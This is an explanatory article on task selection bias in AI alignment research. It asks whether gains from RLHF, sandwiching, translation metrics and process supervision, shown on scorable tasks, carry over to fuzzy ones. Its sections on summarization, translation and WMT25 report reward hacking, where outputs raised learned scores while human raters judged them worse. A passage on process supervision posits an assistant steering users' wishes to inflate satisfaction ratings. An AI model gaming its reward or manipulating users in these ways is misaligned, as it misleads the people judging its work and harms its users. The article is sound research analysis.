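# Task selection bias in AI alignment research: do methods proven on measurable tasks work on fuzzy ones?

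## Measurable tasks, fuzzy tasks and the selection problem

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as people intend. When a system answers a school mathematics problem, anyone with the answer key can mark it in seconds, and different markers will give the same mark. There is no answer key when a system advises a woman on whether to report her brother's tax fraud. Two thoughtful judges may disagree about the advice, and fluent prose may persuade both of them even if the advice is poor.

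Researchers mostly demonstrate alignment methods on tasks like the mathematics problem, for good reasons, but people want the methods at least as much for tasks like the advice. *Task selection bias* is the error of assuming that a method's average gain on tasks chosen because they could be scored equals its average gain on all tasks. The error may be large, small or zero, depending on how much the method helps on tasks where nobody has measured it, which is hard to find out.

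### Where the score comes from

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model a great deal of knowledge but no particular tendency to use it to help anyone. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) gave the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that had learned a great many facts about illness but, when asked for health advice, tended to write what a random internet user might have posted.

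Developers try to close that gap with further training. They often start by having the model imitate good example answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, each response receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. After many thousands of rounds, the way responses are scored largely determines how the model behaves.

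In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score usually comes from a reward model. People compare pairs of responses and record which one they prefer. The reward model learns to predict those choices, and it can then score responses that no person has read. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about, and with enough optimization, higher scores stop corresponding to better responses. Cotra recounts a 2020 experiment on summarizing Reddit posts in which training too hard against the reward model produced repetitive and offensive summaries. The experimenters had to add a penalty for straying far from human examples.

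Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, which checks an answer against a reference or a test. For mathematics, it may compare the final number with the key, and for code it runs the program on test cases. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that work done in advance can make verification easier. Reading code for mistakes is tedious, but once somebody has written test cases with good coverage, a machine can quickly check any number of solutions. No such preparation would produce a verifier for the example of the woman with the brother.

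### Two questions that often pass for one

People in the field commonly sort tasks into "easy to verify" and "hard to verify". This conflates whether a trusted score exists with whether people can reliably tell a good output from a bad one.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A *crisp* task has clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on the correct answers. A *fuzzy* task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. They treat the two terms as ends of a spectrum and credit them to a 2024 essay by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. A fuzzy task is also *hard to supervise* if human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. Having enough judges vote cancels out random errors, but not errors that the judges share. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues use these definitions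 to argue that handing alignment research to AI agents could produce convincing but mistaken safety assessments.

| Task | Does a trusted score exist? | Is human judgement of the output reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Yes, the proof holds or it fails | Mostly, among experts, though a long false proof can fool them |
| Spotting a bus in a picture | Only by asking people, since nobody can write out the rule | Yes |
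| Writing ordinary prose | No | By and large, yes |
| Assessing a contested political claim | No | In dispute |
| Judging what a safety experiment implies | No | Often not |

The bus example is an unusual fuzzy task because people rarely disagree about buses. Bowkis and colleagues classify it as fuzzy because it is hard to specify why the answer is right. Prose is the more important case. Bowkis and colleagues think current models' good writing is better explained by training on writing itself, with human feedback or the model's critiques of its own work, than by training on mathematics and code carrying over to fuzzy tasks. If they are right, good prose is weak evidence of transfer.

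The political claim is hard to judge for a different reason. Judges who disagree about whether immigration harms a country may differ over facts or over what counts as harm, and only a disagreement over facts clearly means that someone is wrong. A task isn't hard to supervise just because judges disagree about it, or because checking it takes a lot of time or resources. Wei's example is a novel diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes a moment to propose and years to test, though a true answer exists. The LessWrong essay *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares the usual two-way split to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. One reader replied that tasks that are hard to check only because of the time or resources required will probably be automated much sooner than the rest.

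A fuzzy task can also have an exact score. Suppose a dataset contains a thousand pairs of chatbot responses, each labeled with the response a person preferred. A reward model that predicts 700 of the choices scores 70%, and anyone can recompute that figure. But the score measures how often the model matched the choices those people made on that occasion, not whether they chose the better response.

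*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) shows what it takes to build such a score for a very fuzzy task, judging proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers rated model-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their differences in pairs, and rated the proposals again. Before discussion, when a researcher preferred one of two proposals, other researchers' ratings agreed an estimated 53% of the time. For preferences held with strong confidence after discussion, the figure was 68%. The team then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs with 77% agreement. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the proposal the researchers preferred in 60% of these pairs, give or take about ten percentage points.

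This was sensible work, and Baig and colleagues are open about the filtering, but it leaves the benchmark with the clearer cases of a fuzzy task. The benchmark mostly excludes pairs on which capable people still disagreed after discussion, so a model's 60% score doesn't measure how well it would do on those. Selection for measurability can therefore happen within a task as well as between tasks.

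### The size of the bias

The problem has an exact form. Let *g* be a method's gain in some domain, for instance the rise in the percentage of good outputs, and let *e* be the chance that researchers test the method in that domain. Write E[·] for the average over all domains of interest. The true average gain is E[*g*]. The tested average counts each domain in proportion to its chance of a test, which makes it E[*ge*]/E[*e*]. Subtracting one from the other gives

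E[*ge*]/E[*e*] − E[*g*] = (E[*ge*] − E[*g*]E[*e*])/E[*e*] = Cov(*g*, *e*)/E[*e*].

Cov(*g*, *e*) is the covariance, which is positive when domains with large gains also tend to be more likely to be tested. Because it is divided by E[*e*], a given covariance causes a larger bias when tests cover few domains.

In an invented example, ten domains matter equally. Researchers test a method in four of them, where it gains 20 points, and leave six untested, where it would gain 5. They report a gain of 20, but the true average is (4 × 20 + 6 × 5)/10 = 11, so the bias is 9 points. In the formula, E[*ge*] is 8 and E[*g*]E[*e*] is 11 × 0.4 = 4.4, so the covariance is 3.6, and dividing by E[*e*] = 0.4 gives the same bias of 9 points. If each untested domain mattered twice as much as each tested one, the true average would fall to 8.75 and the bias would grow to 11.25.

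Survey statisticians have faced this problem for decades, because people who answer a survey differ from people who don't. *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) cites a 1988 result by Bethlehem that the bias from missing answers depends on the covariance between the quantity of interest and the probability of responding. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) presents the statistician Xiao-Li Meng's 2018 version, for cases in which each unit is either in the sample or not. The error equals the correlation between the outcome and being in the sample, times √((*N* − *n*)/*n*), times the standard deviation of the outcome, where *n* is the sample size and *N* the population size. For the ten domains, the correlation is 1, the square root is about 1.22 and the standard deviation is about 7.35, so the error is again 9.

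That paper's warning that a large survey sample does not guarantee accuracy applies directly here. Ten thousand more mathematics problems would shrink the error bars around the 20 but leave the 9 points of bias unchanged. Here *n* is the number of domains, so adding problems from a domain already tested does not increase it.

The bias is zero whenever a method's gain in a domain is uncorrelated with the domain's chance of being tested. This holds on average if researchers choose domains at random, and it holds however unevenly they test if the method's gain is the same everywhere. The bias can also be negative. If models already score 95% on the popular tests, a new method has almost no room to improve there, and it may help far more in a neglected domain where they score 40%.

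In practice, nobody would know the 5 in the example, because the gain in an untested domain is unknown. Assuming a low gain and concluding that the method fails to transfer would be a second mistake, opposite to the first. Estimating the covariance requires a measurement from outside the usual test domains.

### Why researchers test where they know the answers

There is better evidence about *e* than about *g*. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Exact matching, which counts a response as right only if it equals a stored answer, was used in 81.3% of them and was the only scoring method in 40.7%. Human ratings were used in 13.0%, and another language model acted as judge in 17.1%. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks. Convenience also affected the choice of questions. 12.3% of the benchmarks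 drew all their items from readily available datasets, and another 27.0% drew some.

These figures describe benchmarks rather than trials of alignment methods, and a literature search for the word "benchmark" will tend to find tasks with scores. Still, the benchmarks lean heavily towards tasks with answer keys. Wei makes a stronger claim, based on experience rather than a count, that virtually every popular benchmark of the past ten years has had objectively right answers and checking that is fast, low-noise and needs few resources. Wei also says a benchmark without these features would struggle to become popular.

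Researchers have good reasons to choose measurable tasks. An answer key is quick to apply, so a team can try fifty variants of a method in the time a panel of experts would need for one. Two laboratories that apply the same key to the same outputs will also get the same number, whereas two panels might not, given that Baig and colleagues started from 53% agreement. The strongest reason is that a key exposes a method's mistakes. Many alignment methods aim to help people judge work that they can't judge well unaided. If such a method goes wrong, its users may come away confident and mistaken, and asking them how it went will not reveal the problem. Even Bowkis and colleagues, who focus on tasks without clear criteria, say that most of the follow-up research they propose needs a stand-in task with known ground truth, meaning an answer that everyone accepts independently of the method under test.

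Testing on known answers is a sound way to find out whether a method works at all. But the size of the gain may not carry over to fuzzy tasks if it depends on the same feature of the task that made the test possible. This can happen in at least three ways.

Some methods, such as RLVR, need a verifier during training. They cannot be applied directly to tasks without one, so any gain on those tasks has to come from training on other tasks. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, because a quick and accurate check allows many training steps with a lot of information in each. If this is even roughly right, *g* and *e* share a cause.

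The model may also already know the answers. Questions with agreed answers tend to be old, and old questions are all over the internet. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from earlier ones, which raises the odds that a model met the items in pretraining. A method for drawing out a model's knowledge will look good when the model already has that knowledge. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) raise this concern about their own experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Multiple-choice questions like theirs are fairly common on the web, so their model had in effect practised the task. They expect alignment to matter most on tasks unlike anything in training.

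Researchers also tune their methods on the tasks they measure. They keep prompts that raise the score and drop those that don't, so after a year the method fits its test domains closely, even if no one cheats. The method can't be tuned this way for domains that have no score.

### Sandwiching

In 2021, Cotra proposed *sandwiching*, an experimental design that imitates situations in which people can't reliably check a model's work, while still giving researchers a way to check it. Researchers choose a model whose ability on some task lies between those of two groups of people. The less able group tries to get expert-quality work out of the model, using any help except the experts'. The experts then judge how close they came. In Cotra's examples, people who can't program try to train a coding model as well as software engineers could, and people who know only one language try to do the same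 for a translation model with the help of a dictionary. The non-experts represent humanity facing AI systems that know more than it does, though humanity won't have experts to check the results.

Cotra intended the design for fuzzy tasks, such as health advice, where a programmer can't simply write down an adequate training signal. When Bowman and colleagues ran an early version at Anthropic in 2022, they simplified it in two ways. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and a stored answer key replaced the live experts, which restricted the experiment to questions that had an answer key.

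The study used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU draws on practice exams in specialist subjects, from high school to professional level. QuALITY's questions are about short stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. Five people worked on each set, answering 100 questions with the help of a chatbot and another 100 without it.

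| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model clearly outperformed both unaided people and the model alone, but fell short of the experts. The averages come from four people per set because the team excluded one participant from each group. The sandwiching design requires a model that outperforms unaided participants, and these two had scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model. Excluding them makes it harder to see cases where the model's help is useless. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which nobody supervising a superhuman system could expect.

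On 84 of the MMLU questions, the combined vote reached 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, but it was right on only 81% of them. Without the answer key, nobody would have known that nearly one in five of these answers was wrong.

There was also a slight hint that gains varied with fuzziness within the experiment. Participants working on QuALITY found the model more useful for factual questions than for questions of interpretation. One wrote that the more open to interpretation a question was, the more the model seemed to invent things or seize on weak evidence. Bowman and colleagues report this from participants' notes and did not score the two kinds of question separately.

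Later work has not extended the method far into fuzzy tasks. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike (2025) writes that Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 directing its research on scalable oversight (methods that help a weaker supervisor judge or train a stronger system) at hard fuzzy tasks, without much progress. He contrasts this with areas that have a metric, such as the "performance gap recovered" for models that learn from weaker supervisors. His best guess is that fuzzy tasks with labels don't benefit from reasoning, so techniques built on reasoning have nothing to improve. If he is right, the labelled fuzzy tasks are unrepresentative, and task selection bias could lead researchers to underestimate how well the same techniques would work on unlabelled ones, rather than overestimate it.

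Bowkis and colleagues still recommend sandwiching in 2026, along with a variant in which AI agents tackle research problems that people solved after the model's training data ends, so that the known outcome serves as the answer key. Both designs need someone to have the answer. That is reasonable for a coding task, at least until models overtake the experts. For the woman deciding about her brother, it's far from clear who the experts would be. Researchers could treat moral philosophers as the experts and the general public as the non-experts, but they would then be counting the public as wrong wherever the two groups differed.

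## Translation and summarization: automatic scores against human readers

Translation and summarization fall between the mathematics problem and the question about the brother's tax fraud. The tasks are fuzzy, but a reader who has the original can usually catch a bad output. Both fields had automatic scores long before chatbots, and they were the first where researchers trained language systems on feedback at scale. Researchers can therefore measure the same gain with both an automatic score and human readers.

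BLEU, for years the standard score in translation, counts how many short word sequences in a machine translation also occur in a human reference translation. ROUGE counts the word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written one. Both are crude proxies, since a translation loses points for using "physician" where the reference has "doctor". COMET, a newer metric, is a trained model. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) explains that COMET learns from human ratings of past translations, then converts the source, the machine translation and the reference into numerical form to predict the rating a person would give.

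That description also nearly fits a reward model. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) tested CometKiwi, a small, three-year-old relative of COMET, on picking the better of two translations. It did about as well in German as the two best models previously tested, which were far larger, and better than both in Chinese. The problems that arise when people optimize a translation metric are therefore relevant to RLHF.

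### Summaries of Reddit posts

The summarization experiment that Cotra recounted is the work of Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. At OpenAI, they collected about 65,000 comparisons in which a paid labeler read a Reddit post and chose the better of two summaries. They trained a reward model *r* on these choices, so that the predicted chance of a labeler choosing summary A over summary B is σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). An advantage of one point means a predicted 73% chance. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the summarizer to raise

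*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log[π_RL(*y*|*x*)/π_SFT(*y*|*x*)].

*x* is the post and *y* is the summary. π_RL is the probability that the model in training assigns to that summary, and π_SFT is the probability assigned by the model it started from, which was trained only to imitate human summaries. The second term penalizes the model for diverging from that starting model, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

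Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the Reddit posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback, it was about 65%, even after a correction for the model's longer summaries lowered it by around five points.

The human judgements also took a lot of work. In an earlier project, labelers had given good marks to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues wrote detailed instructions, answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their choices. Labelers ended up agreeing with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other (73%).

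The team then gave the models news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with no further training. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did almost as well as one of the same size trained on that dataset's own summaries, with summaries about half as long. The training did transfer, but only to a similar task, and the standard was low because labelers preferred the first three sentences of an article to the dataset's reference summary. The reward model also transferred, agreeing with labelers on 66.5% of news comparisons, while labelers agreed with each other on 66.9%.

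To test how far they could optimize against the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues relaxed the penalty in stages and had labelers compare the results with the reference summaries. A little optimization improved the summaries, but with more, the predicted quality kept rising while the labelers' preference fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. When the team generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used the reward model to choose.

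ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from the imitation-trained models, but only about 50% of the time, which is chance, on pairs from the model trained on feedback. The reward model agreed with them on 62% of those pairs. A proxy validated on earlier systems may therefore be useless once the systems improve.

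### Translations picked by a metric

According to *RIVAL* (2025), researchers were using reinforcement learning to raise BLEU scores by 2016, and later work moved to other rewards. A simpler way to exploit a metric is to have an unchanged model write many translations and keep the one that scores best. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested this at Google in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 translations of each passage and used a metric to pick one. If the metric needed a reference, they scored each candidate using all the others as references. They then compared the chosen translation with the model's "greedy" translation, which takes the most likely next piece of text at every step.

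One of the metrics was MetricX, a learned metric on which lower is better. Picking translations by MetricX cut the average MetricX score over 14 language pairs from 1.58 to 0.66. That proves little, since the translations were picked for their MetricX scores. The usual safeguard was to evaluate with a different metric, and the average score on XCOMET-XXL, where higher is better, also improved, from 82.3 to 85.5. BLEU fell from 26.4 to 18.1, but learned metrics generally match human ratings better than BLEU does, so most researchers would probably have trusted the learned metrics.

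Human raters marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. By their ratings, choosing translations with a single metric generally brought no improvement over the greedy translation, and in four combinations of metric and language it was significantly worse. In one passage, a Chinese customer phones to ask whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. That translation reads well, but the rater gave it 11 penalty points, compared with 1 for the clumsier greedy version.

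This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure, and it happened here without any training. *Mending the Holes* (2026) documents more such failures of MetricX and finds that they also lead to reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

Earlier studies, from 2022 and 2023, had found that people did prefer metric-picked translations. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that those gains came from fluency and style, which newer models already have, so that what remains is mostly the harm from fluent mistakes. If so, the method's gain depended on the weakness of the system as well as on the task. They also expected worse results on speech transcripts and social media posts, which differ from the text the metrics were trained on, but found no clear effect. In English to German, picking translations by MetricX raised the average penalty on news from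 1.95 to 3.47 and lowered it on social media posts from 1.29 to 1.17, but neither change was statistically significant. The study used one rater per translation and a single translation model, so it could easily have missed small effects.

Kovacs and colleagues found one remedy that worked, which was to rank the 128 candidates on each of several metrics and take the candidate with the best average rank. Raters significantly preferred the result to the greedy translation. The best combination included the old word-overlap scores, presumably because their mistakes differ from those of the learned metrics.

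Training on a learned metric sometimes works. Direct Quality Optimization, a method published in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, uses a learned quality score in place of human preferences. Human evaluation confirmed the gains in translation quality, and a multilingual model improved even in languages left out of the extra training.

### The 2025 contest

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest. In 2025 its organizers began by ranking the systems automatically, averaging scores from two language-model judges and three learned metrics for most languages. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues published that ranking in August in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), warning that it might favor systems that use metrics to choose among their own outputs. Human raters then scored the leading entries in 16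 language pairs.

In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs, but human raters placed it in a tie for first in two. They placed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group in 14.

| From English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human score (0–100) | Its place with human raters | Best machine score |
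|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 78.7 | 1–4 | 79.4 |
| Czech | 87.1 | 2 | 88.7 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 2 | 83.4 |
| Estonian | 70.3 | 5–6 | 78.8 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 8–12 | 85.8 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 5 | 77.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 11–16 | 77.0 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had trained it by reinforcement learning, with XCOMET-XXL and a language-model judge as the reward. The automatic ranking used a smaller XCOMET and the same judging method with other models, and the organizers think this may explain the gap. Averaging five scores therefore did not prevent inflated scores when a developer had trained on similar metrics. Still, the model beat every other entrant in the class for small open models in ten language pairs. Nobody entered the same model without the metric training, so the contest shows that the metrics exaggerated the result but not whether the training helped.

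Egyptian Arabic is the extreme case. When asked for the Egyptian variety, systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of print, and Kocmi and colleagues note that metrics with no label for the target language would probably miss this. This may also explain the results for Command A, a large language model. The automatic ranking put a version tuned for the contest, which also used a metric to choose among its outputs, well ahead of the plain version, but Egyptian raters gave the tuned version 34.6 and the plain version 74.0. In Czech, the raters too put the tuned version ahead, by 82.6 to 76.4. Someone who had tested the tuning only in Czech and expected a similar gain in Egyptian Arabic would have been badly wrong.

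Human ratings can also be unreliable. For English to Chinese, the correlation between different raters' scores on the same material was only 0.23. A researcher who checked the Serbian ratings found correct passages marked as errors and nonexistent words left unmarked, although Gemini stayed at or near the top in a careful second rating of 40 documents. *Hy-MT3* (2026) found its language-model scorer far more consistent than ten human annotators on 651 translations. But an automatic scorer such as MetricX can consistently make the same mistake.

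Work from the 2026 contest still relies on human judgement. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) presents a metric that ranks human-edited machine translations at the top and translations people wrote from scratch in the middle, at 13th on average. The edited translations may really be better, or the metric may favour text that began as machine output. The paper leaves that question to the official human evaluation. There has been some progress in using metrics more safely. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes choosing a translation through a round-robin of direct comparisons between candidates, which tracks human judgement much better than the standard ways of choosing by a quality score.

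### What the source text rules out

People could catch these failures because they could compare the output with the source text, where, for example, the seller said nothing about stock. Stiennon and colleagues remark that an inaccurate summary of a news article is easy to notice by reading the article. A source text allows many good outputs, but it rules out most of the bad ones, and the same ones for every reader.

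The woman's message about her brother is also a kind of source text, but it constrains the answer much less than an original constrains its translation. "Report him" and "talk to him first" are both compatible with every word she wrote. A tax lawyer could check the part of the answer that concerns the law, but no document settles how much loyalty should count against honesty. When two raters disagree about a translation, a third can go back to the original and often show one of them the mistake, whereas a third rater of the advice mostly adds another opinion. Events won't settle the disagreement either, because she will find out how only one of the choices turned out.

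Averaging also helps less here. Combining metrics probably worked for Kovacs and colleagues because the metrics measured the same thing with different errors, which could cancel out. Averaging several people's moral views produces a compromise, which may be worth having, but it's unclear whether this cancels any errors.

Some aspects of translation quality also have no fixed standard. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) finds that machine translations are now more accurate than the human reference but clearly less fluent, and suggests that fluency might deserve more weight in literature or on social media. How much more depends on taste and purpose. In the 2025 contest, fiction got the highest scores of any kind of text. Kocmi and colleagues suggest one possible reason is that raters who look for errors may give high marks to an error-free translation even if it has lost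 the author's voice.

Since 2020, RLHF has spread beyond tasks with a source text. Stiennon and colleagues named dialogue first among the tasks their method might suit. Within two years OpenAI had applied the same method to instructions of all kinds, and that work led to ChatGPT. This is good evidence that the method carries over to fuzzy tasks, and it counts against any simple claim that success on measurable tasks is uninformative about the rest.

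It is weaker evidence that the *gains* carry over by themselves. OpenAI collected new comparisons on the new kinds of request, rather than using a reward model trained on summaries to judge advice. This fits the view of Bowkis and colleagues that models write well because developers trained them on writing. Much of the evidence that the assistants improved is that people preferred their answers, and people can prefer answers that are no more correct.

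Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that where people disagree about the right behavior, researchers' labels are probably the wrong gold standard, and the people affected should help decide what counts as good. Labelers' 77% agreement with the researchers was a sign of good data for summaries, but for advice about the brother, the same figure might only mean that the labelers had learned what the researchers think.

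## Step-by-step feedback in mathematics and beyond

The woman asking about her brother could still check the reasons given for the advice, even though she can't check the advice itself against an answer key or a source text. *Process supervision*, a training method built on this idea, rewards each step of a model's reasoning, whereas *outcome supervision* rewards only the final answer.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, compared the two kinds of feedback and explained why process supervision might make AI systems safer. A system that is rewarded for results may reach them in ways that people don't understand or wouldn't approve of. For example, an assistant trained to maximize its users' reported satisfaction might steer them towards wishes that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rated each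 action on its own, the assistant would gain nothing from such steering. However, they would have to understand each step well enough to judge it.

### A wrong step and a right answer

One of DeepMind's models received a problem about Tyrion, who makes three outings a day and changes his face mask twice on each. The model had to work out how many masks he gets through in two days. Its solution had two steps.

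1. Three outings a day with two masks each make 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day.
2. Because "there are 2 days in a day", he uses 6 × 2 = 12 masks every two days.

Outcome supervision gives the solution full marks because the final answer is right. Process supervision accepts the first step and rejects the second. A *process model*, which learns from such step labels, estimates the chance that each step is correct. If it gave these steps 0.95 and 0.10 (invented figures), the whole solution would score their product, 0.095. An *outcome model*, which learns only from whether final answers are right, would learn to score the same solution near 1.

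The experiment used grade-school word problems. A model trained to imitate people's worked solutions got 22.3% of the answers wrong. Another model, trained on those of its own solutions that reached the right final answer, did almost as well, with 23.5% wrong. But among the solutions with right answers, human raters found faulty reasoning in 11.4% of the first model's and 19.8% of the second's. These two figures are rough because the raters often disagreed, which suggests that steps are hard to grade even in grade-school problems. For the second model, the rate was 7.9% counting only solutions that both raters faulted and 31.7% counting those that at least one faulted.

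Outcome models also judge steps fairly well. The model Uesato and colleagues examined agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Elsewhere, bad behavior can help produce a good result, as when manipulation raises reported satisfaction. If they are right, tests on mathematics underestimate the benefit of process supervision in other domains.

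### Selecting solutions at OpenAI

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger comparison, using models built on GPT-4 and a harder set of problems called MATH. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. They could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, and they mostly stopped at the first mistake. One reason to stop there, according to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), is that it may be unclear what counts as a correct step once the reasoning has gone wrong.

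A model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and each scoring model picked the one it rated highest. The process model's picks were right on 78.2% of the problems. The outcome model did clearly worse, and only slightly better than majority voting, which takes the most common final answer. The process model's lead grew with the number of solutions available.

The two scoring models had been trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller ones on identical solutions, using the large process model in place of human labelers. Process supervision again performed better. They think DeepMind saw little difference in final-answer accuracy because it had collected much less step feedback.

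They then tested the large models on 234 questions from the AP exams, which cover college-level material for American high school students, and the AMC, an American mathematics competition. The questions were too new to be in the training data.

| Right answers (%), choosing among 100 solutions | Outcome model | Process model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 68.9 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
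| AP Chemistry | 68.9 | 80.0 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 77.8 | 86.7 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 49.1 | 53.2 | 32.8 |
| All | 63.8 | 72.9 | 61.3 |

The process model did best on every exam, while the outcome model did worse than majority voting on three of the four. But chemistry and physics questions with definite answers are close to mathematics. Lightman and colleagues called the shift modest and said it was unknown how broadly their results would hold outside mathematics. They also used the scores only to choose among solutions. Training the solution-writing model on the scores would have given it far more opportunity to exploit the grader's mistakes.

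### From mathematics to law

In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied process models to MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. A small Llama model wrote 16 solutions to each question. Each solution counted as a vote for its answer, weighted by the solution's lowest step score.

Two of the process models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and LlamaPRM800K, were trained on the OpenAI step labels. VersaPRM is LlamaPRM800K after further training on about 84,000 solutions from all 14 subjects. The last three columns show gains in percentage points over an unweighted majority vote.

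| Subject | Majority vote (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | LlamaPRM800K | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | +4.8 | +3.0 | +6.5 |
| Physics | 58.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 | +6.3 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | +2.0 | +1.8 | +7.5 |
| Business | 61.3 | +1.7 | +1.3 | +3.2 |
| Engineering | 51.7 | +1.5 | +0.6 | +3.6 |
| Psychology | 61.6 | +0.7 | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| Economics | 62.0 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +2.3 |
| Law | 35.9 | +0.4 | +1.0 | +7.9 |
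| Computer science | 55.8 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +2.8 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +4.3 |
| Biology | 75.4 | +0.3 | +1.0 | +4.6 |
| History | 49.2 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| Health | 63.4 | +0.1 | +1.1 | +2.1 |
| Other | 55.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +3.5 |
| All | 57.2 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +4.1 |

The Qwen model gained 4.8 points in mathematics but only 1.0 across all 14 subjects. Someone who tested it only on mathematics and assumed the same gain everywhere would have overestimated the overall gain by 3.8 points. This is a direct measurement of task selection bias, and it was possible only because every subject had an answer key.

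Training on the other subjects largely fixed the problem. VersaPRM gained more in law than in mathematics, although the 7.9-point gain in law is only 11 or 12 questions out of 145. Familiarity with the question format doesn't seem to explain the improvement. A version trained on a random mix of subjects did better than one trained on the same amount of mathematics, even on mathematics questions.

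It is less clear that the step labels caused the improvement. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained process and outcome models under the same conditions and had each pick one of 16 solutions. The process model did better in mathematics, as before. Across the 14 subjects, the two were nearly equal, at 65.6% and 65.4%, compared with 57.2% for majority voting. The best method, at 70.0%, was a model that writes a critique of the whole solution and then gives a single verdict. It was trained on critiques whose verdict matched the answer key. A similar model that gives a verdict on every step scored 64.3%.

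Part of the explanation is that a grader's errors add up over a long solution. If a grader wrongly rejects one sound step in fifty, independently each time, a sound five-step solution has a 90% chance of passing and a sound thirty-step solution only 55%. Models also sometimes make a mistake and then correct it, and a grader that stops at the first mistake misses the correction. Many of the step labels were probably also wrong.

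Zeng and colleagues had a larger Llama model assign those labels because experts in fields like law are expensive. They gave the model definitions of good and bad steps, along with the right answer to each question. They checked 30 questions by hand and agreed with 83% of the model's verdicts on solutions it had passed and 70% on those it had failed. When they removed both the definitions and the right answers, agreement on the solutions it had originally passed fell from 83% to 7%. Because they removed the two together, it's unclear how much each mattered, but the labels may have depended heavily on the right answers.

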